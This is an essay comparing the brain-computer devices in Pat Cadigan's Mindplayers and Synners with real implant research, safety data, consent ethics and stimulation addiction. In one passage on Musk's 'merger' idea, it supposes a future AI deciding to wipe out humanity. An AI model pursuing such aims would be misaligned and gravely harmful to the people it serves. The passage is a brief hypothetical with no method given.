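# Pat Cadigan's Synners and Mindplayers beside Real Brain-Computer Interfaces

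## The two novels and the devices they imagine

Pat Cadigan (born 1953) is an American science fiction writer who has lived in London since the mid-1990s. Her first two novels, *Mindplayers* (1987) and *Synners* (1991), are about machines that connect a person's brain to a computer or to another person's mind. She belongs to cyberpunk, a 1980s science fiction movement that imagined a near, mostly urban future of computer networks, altered bodies and overly powerful corporations. Tanya Brown notes in a career survey for Strange Horizons that Cadigan was the only woman in Bruce Sterling's *Mirrorshades* (1986), the anthology that defined the movement. *Synners* won the 1992 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the year's best science fiction novel, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Cadigan, Pat* records a second win in 1995 for *Fools*. Cadigan has no scientific background. In Cyberpunks'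 *An Interview With Cyberpunk Legend Pat Cadigan*, she recalls realizing when she was well into *Synners* that she would have to learn "a whole lot about neuroscience", as well as nanotechnology. She taught herself from books she found in shops and libraries.

The real counterpart of her machines is the brain-computer interface, or BCI, which records brain activity to control a device, stimulates the brain to deliver a signal, or does both. Reading out means recording brain activity and translating it into commands, words or images. Writing in means stimulating the brain to produce a sensation or change its activity. A device that can do one may be unable to do the other. The two terms are useful for analyzing Cadigan's inventions, though her characters don't use them.

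### Mindplay and the madcap

*Mindplayers* began as a series of short stories about Allie Haas, known professionally as Deadpan Allie, including "The Pathosfinder" (1981) and "Nearly Departed" (1983). Cadigan had been trying to sell a different novel to Shawna McCarthy, an editor at Bantam Spectra. McCarthy didn't like that novel but did like the Allie stories, and the two worked out how to turn them into a book. "Nearly Departed" gives an unusually full description of the machinery in use, though it predates the novel and may not match it in every detail.

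Mindplay is direct contact between two minds through machinery attached to the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. The eyes have to come out so the machinery can reach the nerve. People in this future are used to it, and many have swapped their natural eyes for "biogems", artificial ones that look like precious stones. A lawyer with carnelian eyes remarks to Allie that it is unusual for someone in her position to have kept her own.

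*Mindplayers* introduces the technology through a cruder related device, the madcap, which gives its wearer a temporary psychosis for recreation. Jerry Wirerammer, a friend who deals mainly in bootleg drugs, brings one to Allie's flat, and she tries it "on a dare", as the novel's first sentence puts it. It is a padded helmet with a wraparound eye-shield and built-in reservoirs of anaesthetic, sedative and "madness" in measured doses. The padding moulds itself to her skull. After a local anaesthetic numbs her eyes, the connections slide under the lids and around the eyeballs to the optic nerve, and she sees a burst of colour as they touch it. The madcap then inhibits some neurons and stimulates others, acting on all the relevant ones at once, so that her brain chemistry shifts smoothly and she feels no dizziness or pain.

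Her madness is conventional, by her own account. Because Jerry is wearing a white shirt, she concludes that if anyone coughs, a machine on the roof is beaming thoughts at her. Someone coughs, and a pleasant male voice tells her that she is the One Chosen. After about two minutes, by her later estimate, an alarm sounds and the madcap begins its closing sequence. It separates the chemistry it added from her own, cleans it out, sedates her, disconnects and puts her eyes back. The sequence runs smoothly, but she still hears the voice, which scolds her for telling when she mentions the machine on the roof.

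The reason comes out afterwards. Jerry's madcap was an unfinished experimental model without a "restore setting", which a user needs even when the clean-out has worked. Allie had assumed that the episode was over once the drugs were gone. In the novel, removing what the machine put in and returning the brain to its former state are separate operations, and this madcap could perform only the first. Nearly all it does is write to the brain, and the only hint that it also measures anything is that it can somehow distinguish its own chemistry from hers.

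Paolo Segretti, the lawyer, tells her that a madcap is technically a form of mindplay, though people normally use "mindplay" for contact between two minds. His office has a machine for that kind of contact. It is a block about seven feet by ten, with two cushioned slabs to lie on and two openings the size of small ovens, one for each person's head.

"Nearly Departed", available online in *Lightspeed* magazine, describes the procedure from the point of view of Allie, the practitioner. She would first give a living client a relaxation exercise, such as making colours, building landscapes or running mazes. She calms herself, removes her eyes and lowers them into a tank of solution. She holds the connections under her eyelids, and they creep inward to the optic nerves on their own. Within moments she loses awareness of her body and passes through the system into the other mind. After a brief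 disorientation, which she describes as crossing the barriers of personality and identity, she is among someone else's pictures and memories.

Her experience there is much richer than sight. An abandoned line of verse reaches her together with the walk in the summer rain that prompted it, the taste of the water, and the poet's frustration at giving up. The poet's mind also reacts to her. It tenses at the arrival of something new, then treats her as one more thought. When it tries to "think" her, she sends it an image of her own face, and it searches its memories for a match. A living client would be aware of the visit, so she normally makes her presence felt gradually to avoid intruding. In BCI terms, the apparatus has to read from and write to both brains, and to do it with whole memories and feelings.

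The client in this story, unusually, is a dead poet, Kitta Wren. She had signed a contract allowing a search of her brain for unfinished work, and the brain now hangs in a canister while a machine keeps a minimum of neurons firing. Allie's connection goes straight to its visual centre because there are no eyes to bypass. The procedure's supervisor explains that a dead mind still contains memories, talent and personality but can volunteer none of it, so the mindplayer has to stimulate it to get anything back. This implies that a living client volunteers some of this material.

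The publisher, Orion Books, calls mindplayers "tomorrow's psychoanalysts", which is a fair but incomplete description. They have different specialisms. Segretti is a reality affixer, and the law requires Allie to submit to his services after her treatment for an illegal psychosis. Allie becomes a pathosfinder. Goodreads reviewers describe this as helping clients past blocks in their creative work, and the story supports that description. She looks for a poet's false starts, and for the "back burner" where half-formed ideas sit, to see which of them she can salvage. Licensed neurosis peddlers sell people new anxieties. Segretti knows one who lost his licence for selling his own fears, which broke the trade's rule of using the client's raw material and never imposing one's own mental state. In training, mindplayers practise in the Pool, a shifting landscape that several minds build together.

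Roger Zelazny wrote about a healer who enters patients' minds before Cadigan did, in *The Dream Master* (1966), according to the SF Encyclopedia. Cadigan added the hardware for doing it and a consumer market.

### From "Rock On" to the sockets

The technology of *Synners* comes from a different source, a story of about eight pages called "Rock On", which Lisa Tuttle names as the novel's origin in her introduction to a reissue. Michael Bishop first published the story in his anthology *Light Years and Dark* in 1984, according to Science Fiction Ruminations' *Future Media Short Story Review* (2022). The headnote to the *Mirrorshades* text gives 1985, which seems to be a mistake.

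Its narrator, Gina, is a forty-year-old "sinner". Audiences in her time have lost interest in concerts and tapes and want "rock 'n' roll visions straight from the brain", which they play on screens at home. A band's members all have to imagine the same thing at once, so they need a synthesizer, which now means a person with sockets in her head. The others channel their imaginings through her, and she merges and strengthens them until they are worth recording. Gina's line "Synthesizer. Synner. Sinner." connects the job to the name "sinner".

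She is on the run from her contract when a band called Misbegotten finds her in a Boston breakfast bar. She refuses to work for them, so they knock her out, carry her off and plug her in. Five minds press on hers and drag up memories, including one of rocking in her mother's arms at a concert. She can't push them away, but she takes charge. She gives one player the beat she picked up from the rain the night before and makes him live it, brings in a second on the bass theme, and continues through the group until the melody and harmony are in place. The machines record the result, and a man's voice calls it a take and promises to rush it into distribution. Technicians pull the plugs from her head and cover the sockets. Later, when the band wants more, she dares them to hit her again and "shake a socket loose", which she says would give her aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain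 damage.

So the basic apparatus was there by 1984: permanent openings in the skull, removable plugs, signals running in both directions, and a recording that other people can buy. *Synners* keeps Gina's name and her trade but changes the task. A synner in the novel is someone who turns music into pictures, at first with equipment and later directly from the brain. (The publisher's blurb uses the word for a band of outlaw hackers. The hackers are in the book, but the synners are the people who make rock videos.)

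Brain implants are already ordinary when *Synners* opens. They began as a medical treatment. María Ferrández-Sanmiguel's scholarly article *Resilient Cyborgs* (2021) describes how they allow people with brain lesions or psychiatric conditions to function in society. An industry of "feel-good mills" has since grown up. These clinics will implant anyone whose insurance pays, on the pretence of treating depression or seizures.

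Cadigan (1991) introduces the sockets through a diagram. Sam, a young hacker, is looking at stolen plans with Art Fish, an artificial intelligence that lives in the network. Eight small objects drop into eight highlighted areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and a web of red filaments spreads from each. Sam takes them for therapeutic implants and wonders why an entertainment company would want any. Art tells her they are receptors, built to accept a plug. An enlargement of the one in the right frontal lobe shows a pronged device inside a channel too wide to be an axon, the fibre along which a nerve cell sends its signals. A character who has just had the operation looks in a mirror and sees no change except eight holes in his head, though he also now has a small menu of commands for handling the images in his mind.

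According to Ferrández-Sanmiguel, the sockets generate new pathways, alter brain tissue, and affect basic emotions, the sense of movement, and the visual and auditory cortex. A commentary by the website Imaginary Instruments adds that they are organic, unlike the older synthetic implants, and that they carry output from the brain as well as input to it. Customers will pay for the input. Until now, virtual reality has required a headmount and a "hotsuit", a garment full of sensors and stimulators that works on the body from outside and leaves marks on the skin. Entertainment through sockets feels much closer to a real experience because it bypasses the eyes and skin.

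Synners are valuable for their output. With the plugs in, Gina still hears the music and makes the pictures, but she no longer needs tools. She feels that she is inside the music. Images form as she looks at them and change as soon as she thinks of a change. They leave her head as data that others can store and play. The work gets easier with practice, and soon she can hardly remember doing it any other way. Then a band plays for her when she is not connected. The pictures still come but have no way out, until she thinks her head will explode and drives off to find her machine.

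An unplanned side effect of the sockets in *Synners* is that memories can feel like present events. When Gina thinks back to a fall she once performed for a rock video, "she was reliving it": her inner ear spins, the wind rushes into her and she struggles for breath. Another time, she has to hold her head in both hands until she is certain that she is only remembering. Later she watches a riotous street and can't tell what is happening from what isn't. The novel offers no neurological mechanism, but the effect is consistent with the sockets' purpose, since a device that makes recorded images feel like events might well do the same to the wearer's own memories.

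### Mark's stroke and the spike

Diversifications, Inc., a Los Angeles corporation, has bought the patent on the sockets in order to sell entertainment. (Meyers (2019), in the short plot summary *Synners by Pat Cadigan*, says copyright; Ferrández-Sanmiguel says patent, which makes better sense for a surgical device.) The company gives its own video artists sockets early so that it will have something to sell once the first customers have had the surgery. Visual Mark, a celebrated synner worn down by decades of drugs, is delighted to get his. Gina, who has spent much of her life looking after him, accepts hers reluctantly. Gabe Ludovic, Sam's father, is an unhappy employee who hides from work and marriage in virtual reality, and he must take the sockets to keep his job. Accounts of Art Fish's origin differ. Meyers describes an artificial intelligence colliding by chance with a virus vaccine,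 while Ferrández-Sanmiguel describes a virus that became self-aware as hackers fed it information.

Mark stays connected for longer and longer. He comes to think of his body as "meat" and a prison, and his awareness spreads into the network's spare capacity. While he is online, a massive stroke kills his body, but his mind survives as data. The stroke also passes out through his sockets and becomes a self-propagating computer virus, which the characters call the spike. (In neuroscience, a spike is a normal, brief electrical pulse from a single neuron.) The virus crashes communications around the world. When it reaches someone connected through sockets, it finds "sensitive spots" in the brain and causes another stroke. People who are unplugged at the time, including Gina and Gabe, survive. The novel gives the spike a shadow of consciousness but no malice, and compares it to cobra venom.

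This catastrophe depends on the sockets both reading from and writing to the brain. Mark's stroke has to be read out as information before it can leave his head, and that information has to be written into other users' brains as an injury before it can kill them. If the sockets could only read, his damage might still have filled the network, but every other user would have been physically safe. The stroke could not have left his head through sockets that only write, although someone could still have built a harmful signal on purpose.

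The spike threatens Mark's surviving mind and Art Fish as well. They retreat into a small computer that Sam has made from an insulin pump, which draws its power from her body. There they merge into "Markt", a being with two aspects and one consciousness. Sam's pump then gives Gina and Gabe a route into the network that the spike can't use to kill them. They go in through their sockets and fight the spike among simulations of their own worst memories. At one point Gabe relives the punch Gina gave him when they first met, and the face of his physical body, lying on the floor outside the network, bruises again in the same place.

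## How the imagined devices compare with real implants

The sockets in *Synners* do several jobs that real devices do separately, and progress on those jobs has been uneven. Implants that read brain activity can now let a paralysed person hold a conversation. Implants that stimulate the brain can produce the sensation of a touch on a finger or a spot of light. The best-known experiments linking two human brains used no implants and carried only a few bits of information.

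### Reading out

An electrode close enough to a neuron can pick up its electrical pulses. In the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement, the pattern of pulses changes when a person tries to move, even if the muscles no longer respond. A decoder is software that learns which patterns go with which intended movements. To train a decoder to control a cursor, researchers ask the person to aim at targets in known positions. The simplest decoder multiplies the activity at each electrode by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the cursor's speed in each direction. The signals drift from day to day, so the weights need regular correction.

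Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, in 2016. Its N1 implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot sews thin threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the cortex. The company had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports more than 30 by November. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the company's first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device.

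Those participants have used their implants for more than 50,000 hours. Jin (2026) writes in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink trained a general model of neural signals on the recordings, and that some participants now need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. The company has also shown a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target, and it reports a record speed of 11.32 bits per second, which it says is faster than most people manage with working hands. In the usual test, a user selects marked squares on a grid. Each correct choice among N squares is worth about log₂N bits, and mistakes reduce the total. On a 14-by-14 grid a choice is worth 7.6 bits, so 11.32 bits per second would mean about three correct choices every two seconds.

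The fullest record of a speech implant comes from a university trial that followed one man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, for nearly two years (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*). *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, an account by NIH, the US agency that funded the work, names him as Casey Harrell. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run under his scalp to two titanium connectors that come out through the skin, and his carers plug cables into them. This is physically closer to Cadigan's sockets than Neuralink's N1 is, since the N1 lies under the skin and communicates by radio.

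When Harrell tries to speak, a computer counts the pulses and measures the signal strength at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network, a program that learns from examples, turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 phonemes, or distinct sounds, of American English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English. The words appear on a screen, and speech software can read them out in an imitation of his voice from before he fell ill.

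In tests where Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of words right. It was less accurate in his own conversation. By his own strict ratings, 53% of the 183,060 sentences he produced were right at once, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about six using his previous head-controlled mouse. Errors can be fluent because the language model fills in what the signal leaves unclear. For example, he marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. The equipment fills a wheeled rack of computers and can't leave his home, and Card and colleagues warn that one man's results may not carry over to other people.

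In the same family of trials, called BrainGate, two people have also typed by attempting finger movements, and the faster reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). The second participant in Neuralink's own speech trial, VOICE, who also has ALS, produced a phrase by thought in September 2026, according to Darth Sahara's *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026).

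All of these systems depend on the motor cortex, where the brain has already reduced an intention to a set of movements. A direction or a phoneme is small and well defined, so a researcher can ask for a specific one when training the decoder. Visual Mark and Gina export finished scenes, with their colour, motion and mood. The brain activity behind such a scene is spread over many areas, and a researcher cannot independently check what someone is imagining from moment to moment, so it is hard to train a decoder on that activity.

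The nearest real work uses MRI scanners. Regalado's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* (2021) mentions that Jack Gallant's laboratory in California has used them to deduce what images people are looking at. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto went further in *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity* (2023), using an AI image generator to produce recognisable versions of photographs from brain scans. However, their volunteers were looking at the photographs, and the generator supplied much of the detail. Implant users who make things still work through tools. A picture on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page shows Alex, the company's second recipient, writing on a whiteboard with a robot arm, which puts him in roughly the position of a synner before the sockets.

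### Writing in

Researchers have been writing touch into the brain for longer than any other sense. Robert Chmielewski, who was paralysed in a surfing accident, had six electrode arrays implanted in 2019 for a project at Johns Hopkins University. Three of them sent signals from a robot hand into his brain. Regalado describes him squeezing toy footballs that he couldn't see and telling the softer pink one from the stiffer black one. He also used touch to arrange blocks that existed only in a virtual space, which is a small version of what Diversifications wants to sell.

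The long-term evidence covers five people who had their touch cortex stimulated over periods of two to ten years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that they received more than 170 million pulses between them, and that the person followed for ten years could still feel the touches at the end. On average, the current needed to produce a sensation rose slowly. The investigators also recorded 53 occasions when a sensation continued after the stimulation had stopped. Most lasted less than ten seconds and the longest about nine and a half minutes, and none hurt. Like the voice that Allie goes on hearing after the madcap, these sensations outlasted the input that caused them, but they were far milder and faded by themselves.

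Stimulating the visual cortex produces phosphenes, which are spots or flashes of light that don't come from any object. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (Eduardo Fernández and colleagues, 2021) describes a woman who had been completely blind for years and kept one such implant for six months. Stimulating several electrodes together produced patterns of phosphenes that she recognised as certain letters, and she could make out the boundaries of some objects. Neuralink lists a trial of its own visual implant as upcoming and has so far put the device in a blind cat.

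The sockets make a customer feel present in a complete event, which would require controlling sight, hearing, balance, touch and emotion together. A few hundred electrodes in one area of cortex can't do that. Adding more would solve only part of the problem, because researchers would also have to know which neurons to stimulate, and in what order, to produce a given experience in a given person. Work on mice has come closest. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Regalado that his laboratory could use a laser to make mice see things that weren't there, and "run them like puppets".

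Some current work resembles the therapeutic implants that come before the sockets in Cadigan's plot. The German company CorTec is testing whether stimulating the cortex helps people recover arm movement after a stroke, and its second participant had surgery in early 2026, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jhave, 2026), a digest of developments in the field. The same digest describes four experimenters who aimed ultrasound at the brain's smell centre from outside the head and reported smelling a campfire, fresh air and old fruit peel.

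### From mind to mind

Two research groups connected pairs of human brains in 2014. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* describes how Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France, with each letter encoded as five binary digits. The sender, who wore a cap of electrodes, imagined moving his hands for a one or his feet for a zero. In France, a magnetic coil held against the receiver's head produced a phosphene, a perceived flash of light, for a one and nothing for a zero. A four-letter word took 140 digits, including repeats to guard against errors, so sending it at about two digits per minute took more than an hour. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* describes an experiment by Rajesh Rao and colleagues in which one person watched a video game and imagined firing its cannon. A coil over a second person's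 motor cortex then made that person's hand jerk onto the button.

Linxing Jiang and colleagues extended the method to three people in *BrainNet* (2019). Two senders watched a game resembling Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Each sent one yes or no per round by looking at one of two lights flashing at different speeds, which an electrode cap could tell apart. The receiver couldn't see the bottom of the screen and got each answer as a phosphene or its absence. The senders then saw the receiver's choice and could correct it in a second round. Five groups of three averaged 81% accuracy.

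None of these studies transmitted the sender's experience to the receiver. The receivers in the phosphene experiments saw flashes and had to know the code, so the coil worked like a very slow telegraph. Deadpan Allie, by contrast, gets a line of verse along with the taste of the rain that prompted it. Mindplay would need to read and write whole scenes and also translate one person's neural patterns into another's, because different brains don't store a given memory in matching sets of neurons.

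The human implant trials that have grown since then connect people to computers. Neuralink lists trials for controlling devices, restoring speech and restoring sight, but none for joining two brains. Any communication between people happens afterwards in ordinary words, as when Harrell talks to his family and colleagues through a screen and a loudspeaker.

The research most relevant to mindplay is on decoding words that a person thinks but doesn't try to say. Erin Kunz and colleagues studied this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), with four people who had severe speech or movement impairments and electrodes in the motor cortex. Inner speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. When participants imagined saying sentences on request, the decoder got up to 74% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. When participants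 silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, the group could also partly decode number words from their brain activity, though nobody had asked them to imagine those words.

That meant an implant might say aloud something its user had only thought. The researchers tested two remedies. For systems meant to decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. For systems meant to decode inner speech, they added a mental password. The decoder stayed locked until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Harrell's system has a privacy mode that stops the computers from saving his data, but the decoder still turns his attempted speech into words.

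Decoding of imagined speech has kept improving. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* describes a network whose learned representation of neural signals works for both attempted and imagined speech. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's VOICE implant has turned imagined speech into audible words in the patient's earlier voice. These systems still fall far short of Allie's access to a mind. Inner speech is only the part of thought that already comes in words, and Kunz's best results came when people imagined sentences on request.

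### Harm through the link

Cadigan's choice of a stroke has some medical basis. Electrodes that enter the brain can damage small blood vessels, so surgeons watch for bleeding, blocked vessels and seizures after the operation. The best long-term figures come from BrainGate, which followed 14 people for a combined 12,203 days. Xing and colleagues report 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. That is about one serious event for every five and a half years with an implant. About half of the 68 were skin problems, mostly irritation around the connector, and no infection inside the skull required hospital treatment. Two participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when their preventive medication was missing or interrupted.

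Another implant, Synchron's Stentrode, avoids opening the skull. Doctors thread it through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. The device could block that vessel, but scans of the first four Australian participants found no blockages after a year.

Implants also wear out or move. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after roughly three to six years and found damage to their coatings, insulation and tips. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* mentions battery management and lead movement among the problems that followed Neuralink's first human implant, which Noland Arbaugh received in January 2024. Some of the implant's threads pulled back out of his brain, and the company changed its software to make up for the lost signal. This evidence comes from very few people. *Toward the Clinical Translation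 of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review, found 112 studies but only 80 different participants, and fewer than a fifth of the studies measured clinical outcomes.

Unlike the spike, these risks don't pass from one patient to another. A stroke kills tissue by cutting off its blood supply or bleeding into it. Electrodes could record the resulting electrical disturbance, but playing the recording into a second brain wouldn't block an artery there. An implant that only records, like the ones Neuralink uses for cursor control, couldn't deliver the signal anyway. A device that stimulates carries more risk, because too much current can injure tissue or set off a seizure. The touch studies therefore used fixed limits on stimulation and rules for stopping, and Xing and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a safe level for continuous use.

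Tamara Denning, Yoky Matsuoka and Tadayoshi Kohno argued in *Neurosecurity* (2009) that engineers should build protection against malicious interference into neural devices before the devices become common. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), Tyler Schroder and colleagues warned of stolen health data and movements the user didn't intend. They recommended encryption, strict checks on who can change the software, and updates that don't require surgery. They also recommended as little network connection as possible, which would have saved most of the people the spike kills in *Synners*. Both papers are based on what an attacker could do and report no attacks on patients.

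### Markt and Musk's merger

In *Synners*, Mark and the AI Art Fish merge into Markt while hiding from the spike. Musk has proposed merging humans with AI as a deliberate policy. He thinks a future AI might decide to wipe out humanity, and that people can best protect themselves by becoming cyborgs and merging with it. That requires a connection fast enough for human thought to keep pace. Regalado records that in July 2020 Musk gave Neuralink's mission statement as "If you can't beat em, join em". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which has a similar aim. It describes its purpose as bridging biological and artificial intelligence, and plans to use ultrasound. Jhave notes that OpenAI has invested in the company.

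*The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, presents him as the start of this new era, with AI "fused right into his brain". That is an exaggeration. Arbaugh has electrodes in his motor cortex that let him move a cursor, play games and send messages. AI interprets the signals in such systems, and in Harrell's case a language model also helps choose the words. But the decoder is only meant to work out what Harrell is trying to say, and he can correct or reject the result.

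John Donoghue, one of BrainGate's founding scientists, doubts that a faster connection would achieve much. He told Regalado that the brain evolved to take in and send out information at its own speed, and that listening to a podcast at four times the normal rate "doesn't work very well". The results so far are consistent with his view. Neuralink's cursor record is better than most people manage by hand, which weakens an older objection that implants have nothing to offer the able-bodied, but it is still only a pointing speed. Harrell's 56 words per minute is much slower than ordinary conversation. However, those figures come from small patches of motor cortex and don't show what thousands of electrodes elsewhere in the brain might do.

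Musk's argument has another weak point, which more electrodes wouldn't fix. A fast link to an AI helps a person only if the AI acts in that person's interest, and an AI set on wiping out humanity would have no reason to do so. Markt avoids this problem because Mark and Art Fish become a single consciousness, so neither has to trust the other. Mark has also lost his body by then, whereas Musk wants to connect living people. Neuralink's contribution to his aim is mostly engineering: a wireless implant, a robot to insert it, and decoders that need less and less calibration. Jin reports that the company now plans a programming interface for the motor cortex.

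## Consent, addiction and corporate control

### Consent

Few people in these novels freely choose their hardware. Gabe Ludovic's boss at Diversifications, Manny Rivera, catches him hiding in virtual reality and lets him keep his job on condition that he gets sockets. Rivera has had help from Keely, a young hacker who came across Visual Mark's brain scan and the plans for his sockets. Keely turned State's evidence in a case of "unlawful congress with a machine" and went to work for Diversifications to avoid prison. The company keeps him on a "chemical leash", as *Resilient Cyborgs* recounts, and makes him hack Gabe. In *Mindplayers*, Allie is arrested after the madcap episode and must choose between prison and training as a mindplayer. She turns out to be good at the work, so it is easy to forget that she took it up under threat of prison.

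In Cadigan's earlier story "Rock On," musicians break into Gina's brain without bargaining for her consent, and Imaginary Instruments describes them as treating her like a piece of hardware. In the novels, the people applying the pressure usually seek consent first.

Valid consent to research requires that a person has the relevant facts, can understand them and is free to refuse. Gabe isn't free to refuse, and he lacks the facts, because the danger of strokes comes out only later. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* lists 14 participants in a real implant trial, all with weakness or paralysis in all four limbs. Six had spinal cord injuries, six had ALS and two had had a brainstem stroke. Someone who can't move or speak may feel they have little choice about joining a trial, but that pressure comes from their condition, not from the researchers.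 Gabe is healthy and has no medical reason to let anyone open his skull.

The closest rule to Gabe's case is in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. According to a guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, under the Recommendation employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker must actively opt in and may opt out at any time. Employers may not collect neural data outside working hours or for purposes the worker hasn't agreed to, and they need explicit approval before sharing it outside the business.

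Rivera's offer would break most of this. But the guide's workplace examples are mainly tools such as fatigue monitors for lorry drivers and feedback devices for concentration. A worker can opt out of a headband by taking it off, while Gabe would need another operation, and the sockets have already altered his brain tissue. The Recommendation is also non-binding (UN News, 2025), so it constrains employers only where a government has turned it into law.

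In the interview *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*, Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, imagines an employee whose earbuds record brain activity during a call about pay. When the employer offers a 2% rise, the employee hides their delight and asks for 10%. The recording reveals the delight and the fear of asking, so the employer, who could afford 10%, stays at 2%. This kind of pressure requires no surgery or threats, and the employee may have put the earbuds on willingly. Farahany says she is far more concerned about consumer devices than about implants, because regulators watch implants closely and the patients who receive them have a lot to gain.

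Implants also raise the question of how long consent lasts. Participants in a trial often agree in advance that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, accept that this agreement can be valid when signed, but doubt that it settles the matter years later, because nobody can know beforehand what it is like to depend on an implant or to feel it as part of oneself. They answer the objection that people bind their future selves all the time by pointing out that doctors don't generally enforce an advance directive against a competent patient who now disagrees with it. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals and to let participants leave a study without giving up the implant.

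Ethics committees have started to ask what happens to an implant when a trial ends, though their requests can conflict. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch committees, covers two BCI trials. One committee wanted participants to be told that the device would be removed at the end, but it also wanted the researchers to provide continued access, free of charge, if the patient wished it.

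This problem fits Visual Mark best. He is delighted to get his sockets, so the usual worry about coercion hardly applies. But he agrees before anyone, including him, knows what living with them will do to him, and by the time he finds out, what he wants has changed.

### Addiction and reliance

The feel-good mills in *Synners* work on the principle that "the healing force of implants was for anyone, everyone who felt the need". Jones, who is chronically depressed and suicidal, has implants that let him kill himself again and again. He flatlines for a minute or two, then the implants stimulate his adrenal system and he comes back. Mark eventually stops wanting to disconnect at all. Gabe, who was hooked on simulations before he had sockets, likes that he can reload the program at an earlier point when he gets something wrong.

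Doctors have reported a few patients who used brain stimulators compulsively. In 1963 the American psychiatrist Robert Heath published *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, about two patients who could stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. They pressed the buttons often, and not always for pleasure. One kept stimulating a site that made him feel he was about to recall a memory, though he never quite recalled it.

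Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, described a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. She ran the stimulator at 75% of its maximum strength and added short bursts at full strength, although the bursts caused episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. At her worst she used it all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged other people to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that addiction to deep brain stimulation was possible.

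That is the nearest real case to Mark's, and she neglected everything else much as he does. But her electrode produced a sensation, while Mark's sockets give him somewhere else to live.

Experiments like Heath's fed the popular idea of the "wirehead", someone addicted to sending current into the brain's pleasure centre. In Nautilus' *Our Messy Cyborg Past and Future* (2026), the historian Mike Jay, who has written a book on the subject, says that the term dates from the 1970s and that scientists later replaced the idea of a single pleasure centre with one of several neurotransmitters and circuits. By then, wireheads had long been appearing in fiction and film.

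Deep brain stimulation is now a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease. Clinicians normally limit how far patients can change the settings, so few can adjust their own stimulation as freely as Portenoy's patient could. The current concern is whether stimulation causes impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a study that followed 217 patients. Of the 23 who had such a disorder before surgery, 22 had recovered completely a year later, but eight patients developed a new one.

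The current may have had little to do with the recoveries. Parkinson's drugs that act on dopamine can cause these disorders, and surgery lets doctors reduce the dose. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* describes a 12-month comparison with patients who hadn't had surgery. It found no significant long-term difference, and lower doses explained most of the early improvement. A badly placed electrode, or too small a cut in medication, may account for the new cases. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* cites a longer follow-up, averaging six years, in which the share of patients with apathy rose from 3% to 25%. That is nearly the opposite of what a reader of the wirehead stories would expect.

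Some patients enjoy the stimulation. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, seven of the 18 people interviewed had felt unusually high for about two days after a change of settings. Most of the seven liked it and wished it had lasted longer. *Rewiring reward in addiction* describes heroin-dependent patients who reported a euphoria like the drug's when surgeons stimulated their brains during operations. Yet doctors are also testing stimulation of the brain's reward circuits as a treatment for addiction, and *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* reports that clinical scores fell by as much as 56%.

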